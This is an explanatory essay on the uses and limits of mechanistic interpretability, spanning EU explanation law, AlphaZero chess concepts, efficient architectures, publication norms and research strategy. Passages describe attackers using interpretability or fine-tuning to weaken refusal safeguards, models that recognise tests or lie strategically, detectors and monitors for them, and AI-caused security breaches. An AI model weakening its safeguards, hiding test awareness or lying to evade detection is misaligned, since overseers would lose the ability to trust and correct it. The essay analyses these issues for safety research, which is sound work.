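### Explanations owed to people

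The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes without human involvement when they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Under Article 22, a person subject to such a decision can usually ask for human review, give their side and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved.

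Lawyers long disagreed about whether this included an explanation of the individual decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the matter in a February 2025 ruling. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which resisted explaining the assessment, partly on grounds of trade secrecy. The court held that a firm in this position must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The firm may be able to do this by telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result, but handing over the algorithm is not enough.

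The EU's AI Act contains its own right to an explanation, which differs from the GDPR's provisions in several ways. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III.

| | GDPR | Article 86 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those a computer makes alone, with legal or similarly significant effects | Those based on a listed system's output, with similar effects, that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights |
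| Does it cover a human who relies on AI? | Usually not | Yes |
| Who must explain | Whoever controls the personal data | The organisation using the AI system |
| What they must explain | The logic, including which data they used and how | The AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, so it matters most when a person makes the final decision with an AI system's help. Even some of those cases may fall under the GDPR, because the Court of Justice of the EU held in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

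It is not clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, confirms both dates. The delay affects lending because Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The amendment did not change Article 86, so the right formally exists already. But it postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply.

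Under the amended Act, a high-risk system that was in use before the new date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that leaves an old scoring system unchanged might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR would still apply to it. The European Commission has also proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR, but a draft from the Council, which represents national governments, seemed to have dropped them by March 2026, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups.

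### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's model gives each application a score and the bank approves the loan if the total is at least zero. One applicant's file, with made-up numbers, looks like this:

| Item in the file | Points |
|---|---|
| Income | +2.9 |
| Existing debts | −1.1 |
| Two missed payments | −1.6 |
| Postcode | −0.9 |
| Total | −0.7 |

The bank could tell the applicant that it counted two missed payments and would have approved the loan if there had been only one, since the total would then have been +0.1. If one of those payments belongs to somebody else with the same name, a bank statement may be enough to overturn the decision.

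If a bank used a transformer to assess applicants, a circuit diagram might show that a head in layer 10 attends from the end of an applicant's file to the records of missed payments and makes "refuse" more likely, while a head in layer 9 makes it less likely. Even a completely faithful diagram could be useless to the applicant, who cannot tell from it whether the records are correct, whether the bank is allowed to use them, or what would have changed the result.

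In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Golgoon, Filom and Kannan (2024) asked GPT-2 small to identify possible violations of fair-lending law, then used activation patching to find the attention heads involved. Heads 10.2, 10.7 and 11.3 (the first number is the layer) supported the model's answer, and heads 9.6 and 10.6 worked against it. This may help an engineer at a bank check whether a compliance tool works, but a loan applicant could not base an appeal on it.

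The bank could also find its reason without the diagram, by running the model again on a file with one missed payment. This is close to the kind of explanation that the Court suggested, and it requires no access to the model's internals.

But such an explanation can be true and still mislead. In the example, a neutral postcode would also have reversed the decision, by raising the total to +0.2. A bank that wanted to avoid discussing postcodes could mention only the missed payments. If people of one ethnic group mostly live in that area, the applicant would not learn the fact that mattered most for a discrimination claim. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer federation, argues that the right is worthless unless the explanation lets people recognise a possible violation and complain about it. It recommends that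 organisations explain significant decisions without being asked, and promptly give reasons when they refuse to explain.

Internal methods are more useful to a regulator than to an applicant. A model might infer somebody's ethnicity from their name, school and postcode together, so changing any one of these would make little difference. An auditor could train a probe to find the inferred attribute in the model's activations, then remove that direction. If decisions change, that would be evidence that the model uses the attribute, which is hard to get by editing one item at a time. However, this only supports examining representations, and many credit scores come from statistical models that are much simpler than transformers and have no attention heads.

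Some of the information the law calls for isn't in the model. Article 86 requires an explanation of the role the AI system played. That explanation might be that a loan officer saw the model's score and agreed with it, as the bank's officers nearly always do. BEUC also wants explanations to reveal poor human oversight and biased data. A complaint about biased data concerns how the model was trained, but the complainant needs to know what was in the data, not how a circuit formed from it.

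### Learning from what models have learned

A model that outperforms every human at a task may have learned something that people would like to know. The best-known attempt to extract such knowledge concerns AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that strong human players might not know.

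The researchers compared the activations along the line of play AlphaZero chose with those along a worse line, and searched for directions that separated the two. Most directions found this way are useless to people, so they applied two filters. One tested whether a concept could be taught, by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and checking whether it then chose better moves in new positions of the same type. The other tested whether the concept was new, by checking how well patterns found in human games could account for it.

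In a study, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles based on the concepts, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles.

The human study was preliminary, as the researchers said. If each of the four players had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved about 6% of the time. All of them also went through the same stages, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style of puzzle. The filters are stronger evidence than the human scores, because the researchers could repeat them for many concepts and check the student network's moves against AlphaZero's. But the filters show that another network can learn a concept, which is easier than showing that a person can.

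The grandmasters learned from examples alone, because nobody had words for the concepts. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, suggest that a language model could explain them. It would track what a player already understands, invent a name for the new concept, and set puzzles just beyond the player's ability. This is only a proposal, and Kim and colleagues expect it to be hard to evaluate, because each student's replies shape the lesson and people may be unable to judge directly whether superhuman knowledge is correct. When a model might be deceptive, they recommend inspecting its internals rather than talking to it.

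In biology, researchers have mostly begun by checking whether a model's features match what is already known. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a language model that reads proteins as strings of amino acids. They found up to 2,548 features per layer that corresponded to known biological concepts, such as the sites where a protein binds to other molecules. These features covered up to 143 concepts, while at most 46 neurons per layer matched known concepts, covering only 15. The matches are good evidence that the method recovers real biology, but they aren't new discoveries. Simon and Zou also used the features in a more novel way, to suggest labels missing from protein databases, which biologists can then check.

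In early 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente proposed a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. They analysed a model trained on DNA fragments that circulate in the blood and concluded that it relied heavily on fragment length to classify patients. Length is easy to measure, so other laboratories can test the idea without the model.

Such a finding is still a hypothesis about the disease. How a laboratory stores and processes blood can affect fragment length, so if patients' samples came from one clinic and healthy people's from another, a model that seemed to detect Alzheimer's might only be detecting which clinic a sample came from. An accurate explanation of the model would not reveal this mistake, because the model really would be using fragment length. Ruling it out requires testing the model on samples from new patients, handled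 the same way as those from healthy people.

Even a real association might not make a useful test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people tested have the disease, and the test gives the right result for 80% of those who have it and 80% of those who don't. It correctly identifies 80 patients but also flags 180 healthy people, so fewer than a third of the positive results are right.

A sceptic could add, probably correctly, that researchers already knew fragment length was informative in cancer and could have tried it for Alzheimer's without a neural network. As with the mismatched prompts in Anthropic's training data, interpretability helps by shortening the list of things to try, so its value depends on how long the list was. None of these studies required finding a circuit or explaining how one forms. The chess researchers did use a less-trained AlphaZero, but as a student, not to study how the concepts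 had developed.

### Stronger and cheaper models

Potts argues that critics underrate how much interpretability has improved AI systems. He cites Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 developed a way to see what the parts of an image classifier responded to and used it to design a better classifier. He also credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to two language-model architectures, H3 and BASED.

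Both address a weakness of attention, which compares each token with every earlier one. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore needs about half a million comparisons, and a text of 10,000 needs about 50 million. State space models instead keep a fixed-size summary, called a state, and update it as each token arrives, so the computation grows only in proportion to the text's length. In 2022 they were still clearly worse than transformers at language.

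*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced H3, looked for the reason with two small tests inspired by research on in-context learning. In the first, named after induction heads, a model must recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the text. In the second, associative recall, it must complete "a 2 c 4 b 3 a" with 2. A two-layer transformer scored 100% on both, while an existing two-layer state space model scored about 36% on the first and 86% on the second.

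H3 was designed to do what the other model couldn't. Stripped to its essentials, it works like this:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + k_{t-1}\,v_t, \qquad y_t = q_t \cdot s_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the state after token $t$, $y_t$ is the output, and $q$, $k$ and $v$ have the same roles as an attention head's queries, keys and values. Importantly, the key comes from the previous token. Suppose that "a" has the key (1, 0), "b" has the key (0, 1), and digits have keys of zero. After "a 2 b 3", the state is (2, 3). If "a" appears again with the query (1, 0), the output is correctly 2, the token that followed "a" earlier. The shift by one position serves the same function as a previous-token head, much as the smeared key did in the experiments by Olsson and colleagues.

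H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the two tests. On ordinary text, it came within 0.4 points of a transformer's perplexity, a measure of prediction error. A hybrid with 125 million parameters that kept two attention layers beat the transformer by one point.

The state has a fixed size, though, which limits how much a model can recall. If three keys are stored in two dimensions as arrows 120 degrees apart, like the three colours in the example of superposition, and their values are 2, 3 and 4, reading out the first gives 2 − 1.5 − 2 = −1.5 instead of 2. In *Zoology* (2023), Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this kind of lookup, called associative recall, accounted for 82% of the gap in prediction quality between transformers and a family of efficient alternatives. A transformer with 70 million parameters was better at recall than one of the alternatives with 1.4 billion.

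BASED, which many of the same researchers introduced in 2024, combines a fixed-size state for the whole text with exact attention over a short stretch of recent tokens. Making either part larger improves recall but takes more memory. At 1.3 billion parameters, BASED matched the best efficient models of the time on general prediction and did better on tasks that depend on recall. It generated text up to 24 times as fast as a transformer with highly optimised attention.

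The tests clearly owe something to circuit research, but researchers were already using associative recall to test neural networks in 2014, before the transformer existed. The study of induction heads gave a reason to think that this toy skill mattered for real language, since in-context learning improved just as the heads formed. Someone might have reached the same conclusion a little later by comparing the errors of the two kinds of model.

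That delay determines how far the research sped up AI. Suppose better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every year. A new architecture that saves 10% is worth about eight weeks of progress. But if others would have found the same architecture a month later, interpretability only brought the saving forward by a month. Potts makes the stronger claim that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. He counts much informal analysis as interpretability, including the study of how models represent word positions, which helped make very long prompts possible. Under this broad definition, interpretability has contributed a lot, but that is little evidence of how much research on circuits has contributed.

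Whether faster progress is good depends on what else speeds up. Cheaper models lower costs for users, and they could make it affordable to run a second model as a monitor. They also give safety researchers less time before more capable systems arrive. Some people in the field therefore worry most about findings that make models more efficient without making them easier to control. H3 and BASED fit that description fairly well. The two architectures may also make safety work slightly harder, because researchers developed most circuit methods on transformers, and Barez and colleagues list transfer to other architectures as an open problem.

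Supporters who cite H3 as a practical success of interpretability have to accept that the success was in capabilities, and critics who think interpretability has achieved almost nothing can't also blame it for dangerous acceleration. The evidence suggests that any benefit or harm was small, because these models are modest and the ideas in them had several sources.

This is also the only effect for which research on circuit formation deserves some credit. The designers of H3 needed to know what an induction head does, and they could have learned that from a finished model. But much of the early evidence that the skill was important came from watching it appear during training.

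### Knowledge that helps attackers

If defenders can locate the part of a model that makes it refuse harmful requests, they can check that it works, monitor it and strengthen it. Someone who wants the model to comply can use the same knowledge to weaken that part. Barez and colleagues list malicious exploitation and false confidence among the risks of mechanistic interpretability.

The danger depends on what access an attacker has. An outsider who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't change its activations, although knowing why a safeguard fails might help them choose prompts that get past it. Someone who has downloaded an open model can change anything in it, but fine-tuning is an easier way to remove safeguards. A few hundred steps were enough to defeat most of the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tested. For open models, interpretability therefore gives attackers another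 way to do what they can already do. The added danger would be greater if developers found safeguards that resist fine-tuning and attackers could use interpretability to get around them.

A model's owner may also misuse this knowledge. Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a chatbot's activations contained estimates of the user's age, gender, education and social class. They built a display that lets users see and correct these estimates. A company could use the same estimates to profile its customers without asking them anything, or steer the model to treat one group differently. Persona vectors can also help or harm users, because a vector that reduces flattery when subtracted increases it when added.

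Explanations often turn out to be wrong, and publishing them lets other researchers correct them. Stander and colleagues corrected the first account of the networks that combine shuffles, and Wu and colleagues then corrected theirs. Both corrections were possible because each team could rebuild the earlier work. If a single company had kept the first explanation to itself, its engineers might still believe it. Outside researchers, small developers and regulators also depend on published methods, whereas a well-funded attacker can hire people to rediscover them.

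Supporters of openness often borrow a principle from computer security, that a system should remain safe even when the attacker knows how it works. A safeguard that fails as soon as people learn where it is was never strong, and its owner is better off finding out early. This principle applies much better to models that stay on a company's own servers than to open models. A software company can send users a patch when somebody publishes a flaw, but a developer can't recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a published weakness may remain usable for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

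Attackers and defenders both need to know how the finished model works. An account of how a safeguard formed would be more useful to someone who can influence the training data and might try to stop the safeguard from forming properly. The developer could use the same account to see what to protect, and has the advantage of controlling the rest of the data and testing the model before anyone else uses it.

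## How researchers weigh distant and uncertain benefits

Researchers who analyze circuits in transformers have to justify the work long before anyone can use it. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, requires authors to state the broader impact of their papers, but its template includes a stock sentence for those who see nothing worth highlighting. Because an impact statement can contain nothing specific, abstracts, introductions and discussions are often a better guide to what authors hope their work will achieve.

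### What the papers promise

The table compares the benefits that five groups of researchers named. One group (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) introduced transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder is a sparse substitute for an MLP that makes it easier to follow a circuit through that part of a layer.

| Researchers | Where they named a benefit | The benefit |
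|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Discussion | Eventual confidence that a network is safe |
| Wang and colleagues | Introduction | Anticipating the behaviour of models already in use |
| Singh and colleagues, 2024 | Abstract | Explaining when and why induction heads appear |
| Dunefsky and colleagues | Abstract | Finding circuits that run through MLPs |
| Aoyama and colleagues | Lay summary | More efficient choices of training data and settings |

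Olsson and colleagues discussed safety in the most detail. They called their study a very preliminary step and named specific concerns it touched on, including that abilities may appear suddenly and that in-context learning might be an optimisation process running inside the model. They saw no evidence of the latter. The abstracts on induction-head formation and transcoders report scientific results without saying who might need them.

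The benefit Aoyama and colleagues name goes first to whoever trains the model. More efficient training also means more capable models for the same money, and in their summary they do not discuss whether that could do harm.

These passages are a poor guide to how the research was later used. The transcoder abstract mentions no use outside interpretability, but a later version of the tool replaces the MLPs in attribution graphs, and Anthropic used one of those graphs in its audit of Opus 4.6.

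### Whether to publish

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan worried that understanding networks better would suggest ways to make them more capable, possibly faster than it helped make them safe. They thought the title's question had no general answer, because the balance of benefit and harm differs from one result to the next. They advised showing results with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations first, and publishing the rest widely.

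The advice is sensible but hard to follow, since researchers have to guess how others will use a result before publishing it. A cautious reviewer in 2022, for example, might have held back the study of induction heads because engineers could use it, and the designers of H3 did. But H3 was a modest advance, and keeping the study private would have delayed most of the later research on how the circuit forms, so in hindsight publishing it looks like the better choice.

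The question now also comes up in contracts. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced arrangements for outside assessors to work on site, under protocols that include publication and responsible-disclosure periods. The concern here, unlike Hobbhahn and Chan's, is that outsiders will struggle to tell whether a company is delaying publication for a good reason, such as a security flaw, or a bad one, such as embarrassment.

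### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and six colleagues explained why Google DeepMind's interpretability team had changed course. The team had pursued ambitious interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network almost completely. It now prefers pragmatic interpretability, which uses whatever method solves a chosen safety problem.

A project of the new kind starts from a goal that matters for making very powerful AI go well, which the team calls a North Star. Researchers can rarely work on that goal directly, because it concerns models that don't exist yet. So they choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that should track progress towards the goal. In the audit of Sonnet 4.5, the goal was to evaluate models that can recognise tests, and the proxy task was to suppress that recognition in one model. The team considers a proxy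 good if success on it would make the researchers more confident that they had moved towards the goal.

A proxy task can also test understanding. It may be enough to predict what an intervention will do and then try it. By that standard, Wang and colleagues chose a good task when they predicted that an extra mention of Mary would cause GPT-2 small to make errors.

Smith and colleagues recommend time limits for exploratory work. Researchers decide in advance how long they will follow their curiosity, and ask themselves every few days whether they have found anything. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. When time runs out, the researchers have to show that their insight helps with some real task, even one they picked afterwards. If they can't, they may extend the deadline once. The team accepts that some research, such as designing a new architecture, needs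 longer.

They also give lower priority to toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 small, and most models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. They think these differ so much from frontier models that an investigation can easily end up explaining quirks that won't generalise. They don't rule out such projects, but they want a more convincing goal and proxy task before starting one. The concern is fair, since a tiny transformer solved the task with Mary and John using two heads, while GPT-2 small uses 26. But nearly everything known about why induction heads form comes from models in this group. Researchers can also rerun a tiny model's training hundreds of times with different parts held fixed, which nobody can do with a frontier model.

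One of several reasons the team gives for the change is that models now do things that safety researchers could previously only imagine. People had theorised about evaluation awareness for years, but before 2025 they had seen only minor signs of it, so they had little to study except artificial examples.

The field's successes have also relied on very incomplete explanations. The team broadly thinks that a network has some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messier heuristics that also matter for performance. Researchers have done well at explaining the legible structure but have made little progress on the heuristics.

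The team also concluded from its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders that practical tasks measure progress better than technical scores do. For example, the method did no better than simple steering at suppressing evaluation awareness, although the researchers would have expected it to help.

Smith and colleagues call ambitious work one bet among many and do not want it to stop. They would welcome a complicated method from singular learning theory, which produced the local learning coefficient, if it demonstrably worked on an important task. They think too many researchers choose curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it, though they admit it is hard to tell whether too many work on ambitious reverse-engineering in particular.

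### Discoveries that nobody planned

A commenter on the DeepMind post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before they had their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would bring benefits within ten years. If major discoveries rarely have a theory of impact in advance, as the example is meant to show, demanding one steers people away from the research that matters most.

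The DeepMind team concedes that this might be true, and its members disagree about how much weight to give it. The value of basic science may be concentrated in a few results that nobody could have predicted. Suppose that each of 100 pragmatic projects is reliably worth 1 unit, while each of 100 curiosity-driven projects has a 1% chance of being worth 150 units and is otherwise worth nothing. The second group is worth 150 units on average, against 100 for the first, but it has a 37% chance of producing nothing. A strict time limit would also end a successful project if it looked like the failures for its first two weeks.

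Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental, and that many people sincerely believe they can reduce the risk substantially through small steps. The history of induction heads fits this view fairly well. Researchers discovered the circuit, separated its parts, predicted when it forms, and then developed an alarm that works in tiny models. Each step built on the last. Still, Olsson and colleagues could not have planned that sequence in 2022.

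In a different reply, one participant in the discussion agrees that curiosity produces breakthroughs but questions whether people will be glad of them. Curiosity also drove much of the AI progress that safety researchers now worry about, so this participant would hesitate to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity. This applies Hobbhahn and Chan's worry to the choice of topic.

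The two sides differ less in practice than in principle. Lindsey's team at Anthropic typically starts with an interesting question, tries features, probes and steering until it understands what is going on, and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. Smith and colleagues cite the work on evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 as an example of this approach. So the strongest example of pragmatic interpretability came from a team that explores more freely than the DeepMind post recommends. The DeepMind researchers consider that team unusually successful and don't expect that most readers could copy it.

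A team can get better at a proxy task without getting closer to the goal. The DeepMind post gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. Suppose a detector catches 95% of explicit lies and 10% of strategic ones. On a benchmark where 90% of the lies are explicit, it catches 86.5% of all lies. If only 10% of the lies in real use are explicit, it catches 18.5%. A team that improved the detector from 95% to 99% on explicit lies would raise its benchmark score by 3.6 points and its detection rate in real use by 0.4 points.

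The team proposes that researchers keep looking for ways their proxy could fail, and change it when it stops tracking the goal. This works only if someone can tell when the proxy has stopped tracking it. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

Some critics also think that pragmatic interpretability combines the disadvantages of two approaches. Working with a model's internals takes a lot of resources, and if a project must beat less demanding methods on a practical measure to survive, the surviving projects will be those that improved the measure, whether or not anybody learned how the model works. The critics cite natural language autoencoders, which helped with audits but don't let a researcher tell which part of an activation led to which part of the explanation. This is a serious complaint for researchers who want to understand networks, but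 it matters less to those who want to prevent harm, as long as the measure is a good one. If the measure is flawed, an account of the mechanism may be the only way to find out.

### Anthropic's shorter horizon

A year after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change. Its main project had been a long-term effort to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Lindsey explains that the team's priorities shifted substantially during 2026, towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic's change is more striking than DeepMind's because Anthropic published the founding study of induction heads.

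The immediate reasons for the new agenda were incidents that needed investigating and written reasoning that had become less informative, and the team's production monitors are one result. But the agenda also includes longer-term basic research on how models think and how they generalise from training, at several levels of abstraction. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. This means studying how mechanisms form at the level of traits and tendencies, so a persona vector is closer to what is needed than a map of attention heads.

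An 18-month horizon starting in December 2026 ends in June 2028. In 2025, Amodei hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The team could still reach that goal with its new approach, but it no longer treats a complete account of the network as the way to reach it.

### The case that networks are legible after all

Some researchers are not lowering their ambitions. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had moved away from its original programme because of a mistake. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped find some of the evidence he now rejects.

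That evidence concerned neurons that seem to have several unrelated functions. The most famous one, in an image model called InceptionV1, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Superposition became the standard explanation. If it is right, concepts are grouped into neurons almost arbitrarily, and researchers have to separate them with something like a sparse autoencoder before they can study the network.

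Cammarata proposes instead that neurons group related things and that researchers missed the relation. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, he now thinks the famous neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. He attributes other cases to a pattern he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to respond to offshoots of its original trigger as it learns. One neuron at first responded to the letters "iy", later also to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find two unrelated triggers, but its training history shows how they are connected.

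He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret was almost zero in the original and 99–100% in the new version. In smaller versions, each neuron covered a broader concept, such as many kinds of car, rather than several unrelated ones.

The essay's figures for language models are preliminary. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Some of the increase comes from better tools and newer models, and some from where researchers set the threshold for "one job", as he acknowledges.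 He calls the whole account a working hypothesis.

According to *Media Monitor*, one researcher called the essay the most important AI paper of the year. Potts thought it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

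Cammarata and Hilton could both be right. Labelling most of a model's neurons would be a large advance, but an auditor also needs to know what thousands of them compute together, just as a person can know what every word in a tax code means and still not know how much tax a company owes.

Several researchers tested parts of the claim within weeks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron helps produce "John" in two unrelated contexts, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Shone and Dunlap are both affiliated with Anthropic, Shone through a fellowship programme, so the idea has some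 support there too.

Less encouragingly, the number of neurons needed for each prediction can grow with model size. Goodfire's technical companion to the essay tested a 35-billion-parameter model. When the researchers kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of each layer that the model had selected for a token, the loss rose by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has so many more neurons that it still needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Even if every one of them had a clear label, a full explanation of one prediction would keep getting longer as models grew.

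Even if researchers could interpret every MLP neuron, part of the transformer would also remain unexplained. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition among neurons would cause too much interference, but that something like it probably occurs in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater. Attention heads read from and write to the residual stream. If Linsefors is right, researchers could interpret the MLPs one neuron at a time but would still have to separate the features combined in the vectors that an induction head compares.

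Others doubt that researchers know what they are looking for. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, started from the idea that circuits compete during training and that natural selection might describe the result. The essay comes to focus on a more basic problem, which is that nobody has a satisfactory way to say where one circuit stops and another begins. Researchers could define the parts of an induction head because the task was so simple, but they have no comparable list of parts for most of what a language model does.

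Commercial interest in Goodfire's approach has grown faster than the evidence for it. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes repeated talks between OpenAI and Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

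In November, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, alongside Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but pointed out that the pilot falls short of Altman's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. Goodfire also has an obvious conflict of interest, because OpenAI has considered buying it. OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which will matter more for Goodfire than for most assessors. Still, the arrangement could apply ambitious methods to frontier models, which would test those methods much better than an essay could.

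### A calculation with made-up numbers

Barez and colleagues count opportunity cost among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. People who work on one project can't work on another, so it isn't enough for research to do some good. A rough way to compare projects is to multiply four guesses:

$$\text{value} = P(\text{works}) \times P(\text{in time}) \times P(\text{used}) \times \text{risk reduction}$$

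The first two factors together give the chance that the research succeeds in time. The third is the chance that a developer acts on the result, and the last is how much that would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose that a team of ten could spend three years on a theory of how dangerous mechanisms form, on a monitor that reads the activations of deployed agents, or on more realistic behavioural tests. Suppose also that nobody else would do the work. All the numbers here are invented.

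| Project | Works | In time | Used | Risk reduction (percentage points) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of formation | 10% | 50% | 50% | 4 | 0.100 |
| Internal monitor | 50% | 90% | 60% | 0.35 | 0.095 |
| Behavioural tests | 70% | 100% | 80% | 0.15 | 0.084 |

The theory ranks first despite its 2.5% chance of both succeeding in time and being used, because it would do so much good. But choosing it means giving up the monitor, so the net benefit is about 0.005 points. If the theory's chance of working were 9% instead of 10%, the monitor would rank first.

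If dangerous AI arrives much sooner, the chance of being ready in time falls to 10% for the theory and 70% for the monitor, and stays at 100% for the tests. The values become 0.020, 0.074 and 0.084, which reverses the ranking. Someone who found Cammarata's essay convincing might double the theory's chance of working, but that would raise its value only to 0.040, not enough to offset the shorter timeline. This is probably why people who agree about the science can disagree about strategy.

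Automated research could change this ranking. In *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, tsogt argues that weaker models can interpret larger ones, so researchers should hand the work to AI now. Cammarata also wants to test explanations with large numbers of AI agents. If this works, a theory that would have taken decades might take a year or two. If automation raised the chance of being in time, even with short timelines, to 60% for the theory and 100% for the monitor, the theory's value would rise to 0.120 and it would rank first again.

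That is the value of having the theory, but the team has to estimate what its own three years would add, because AI systems might have produced the theory anyway. Suppose that without the team's early work, the chances of being in time would be 50% for the theory, 50% for the monitor and 60% for the tests. The team then gets credit only for the value its work adds beyond what those chances would have given.

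| Project | Long timelines | Short timelines | Short timelines, automated research: value of the result | The same: what the team adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of formation | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.120 | 0.020 |
| Internal monitor | 0.095 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| Behavioural tests | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.034 |

Automating research can make a theory of circuit formation more valuable and human work on it less urgent. It also strengthens the case for monitors, because companies will need to supervise the AI systems doing the research before those systems have explained anything.

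The result depends heavily on how much groundwork the automated researchers need. If the team's work raised the theory's chance of being in time from 20% to 60%, it would add 0.080, more than either alternative. This might happen if people first had to work out how to tell a correct explanation from a plausible one. AI agents could write thousands of explanations a day, but even two skilled teams' explanations of a network with one hidden layer were plausible yet incomplete. Wu and colleagues attempt to check explanations by turning them into mathematical guarantees. They developed this method on toy networks that have no use in themselves, and a two-week limit and a preference for frontier models would discourage that kind of research.

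The calculation also leaves out how many people already work on each project. A tenth team building monitors adds less than the first, so even someone who accepts the short-timeline column should want a few people working on theory. The guesses for the theory are also much less certain than the others. Developers can estimate how often monitors work because they have built them, but nobody has built a theory of how dangerous mechanisms form, and a reasonable person could put its chance of working anywhere from 1% to 30%. With long timelines, its value would then range from 0.01 to 0.30, so it could rank anywhere from first to last.
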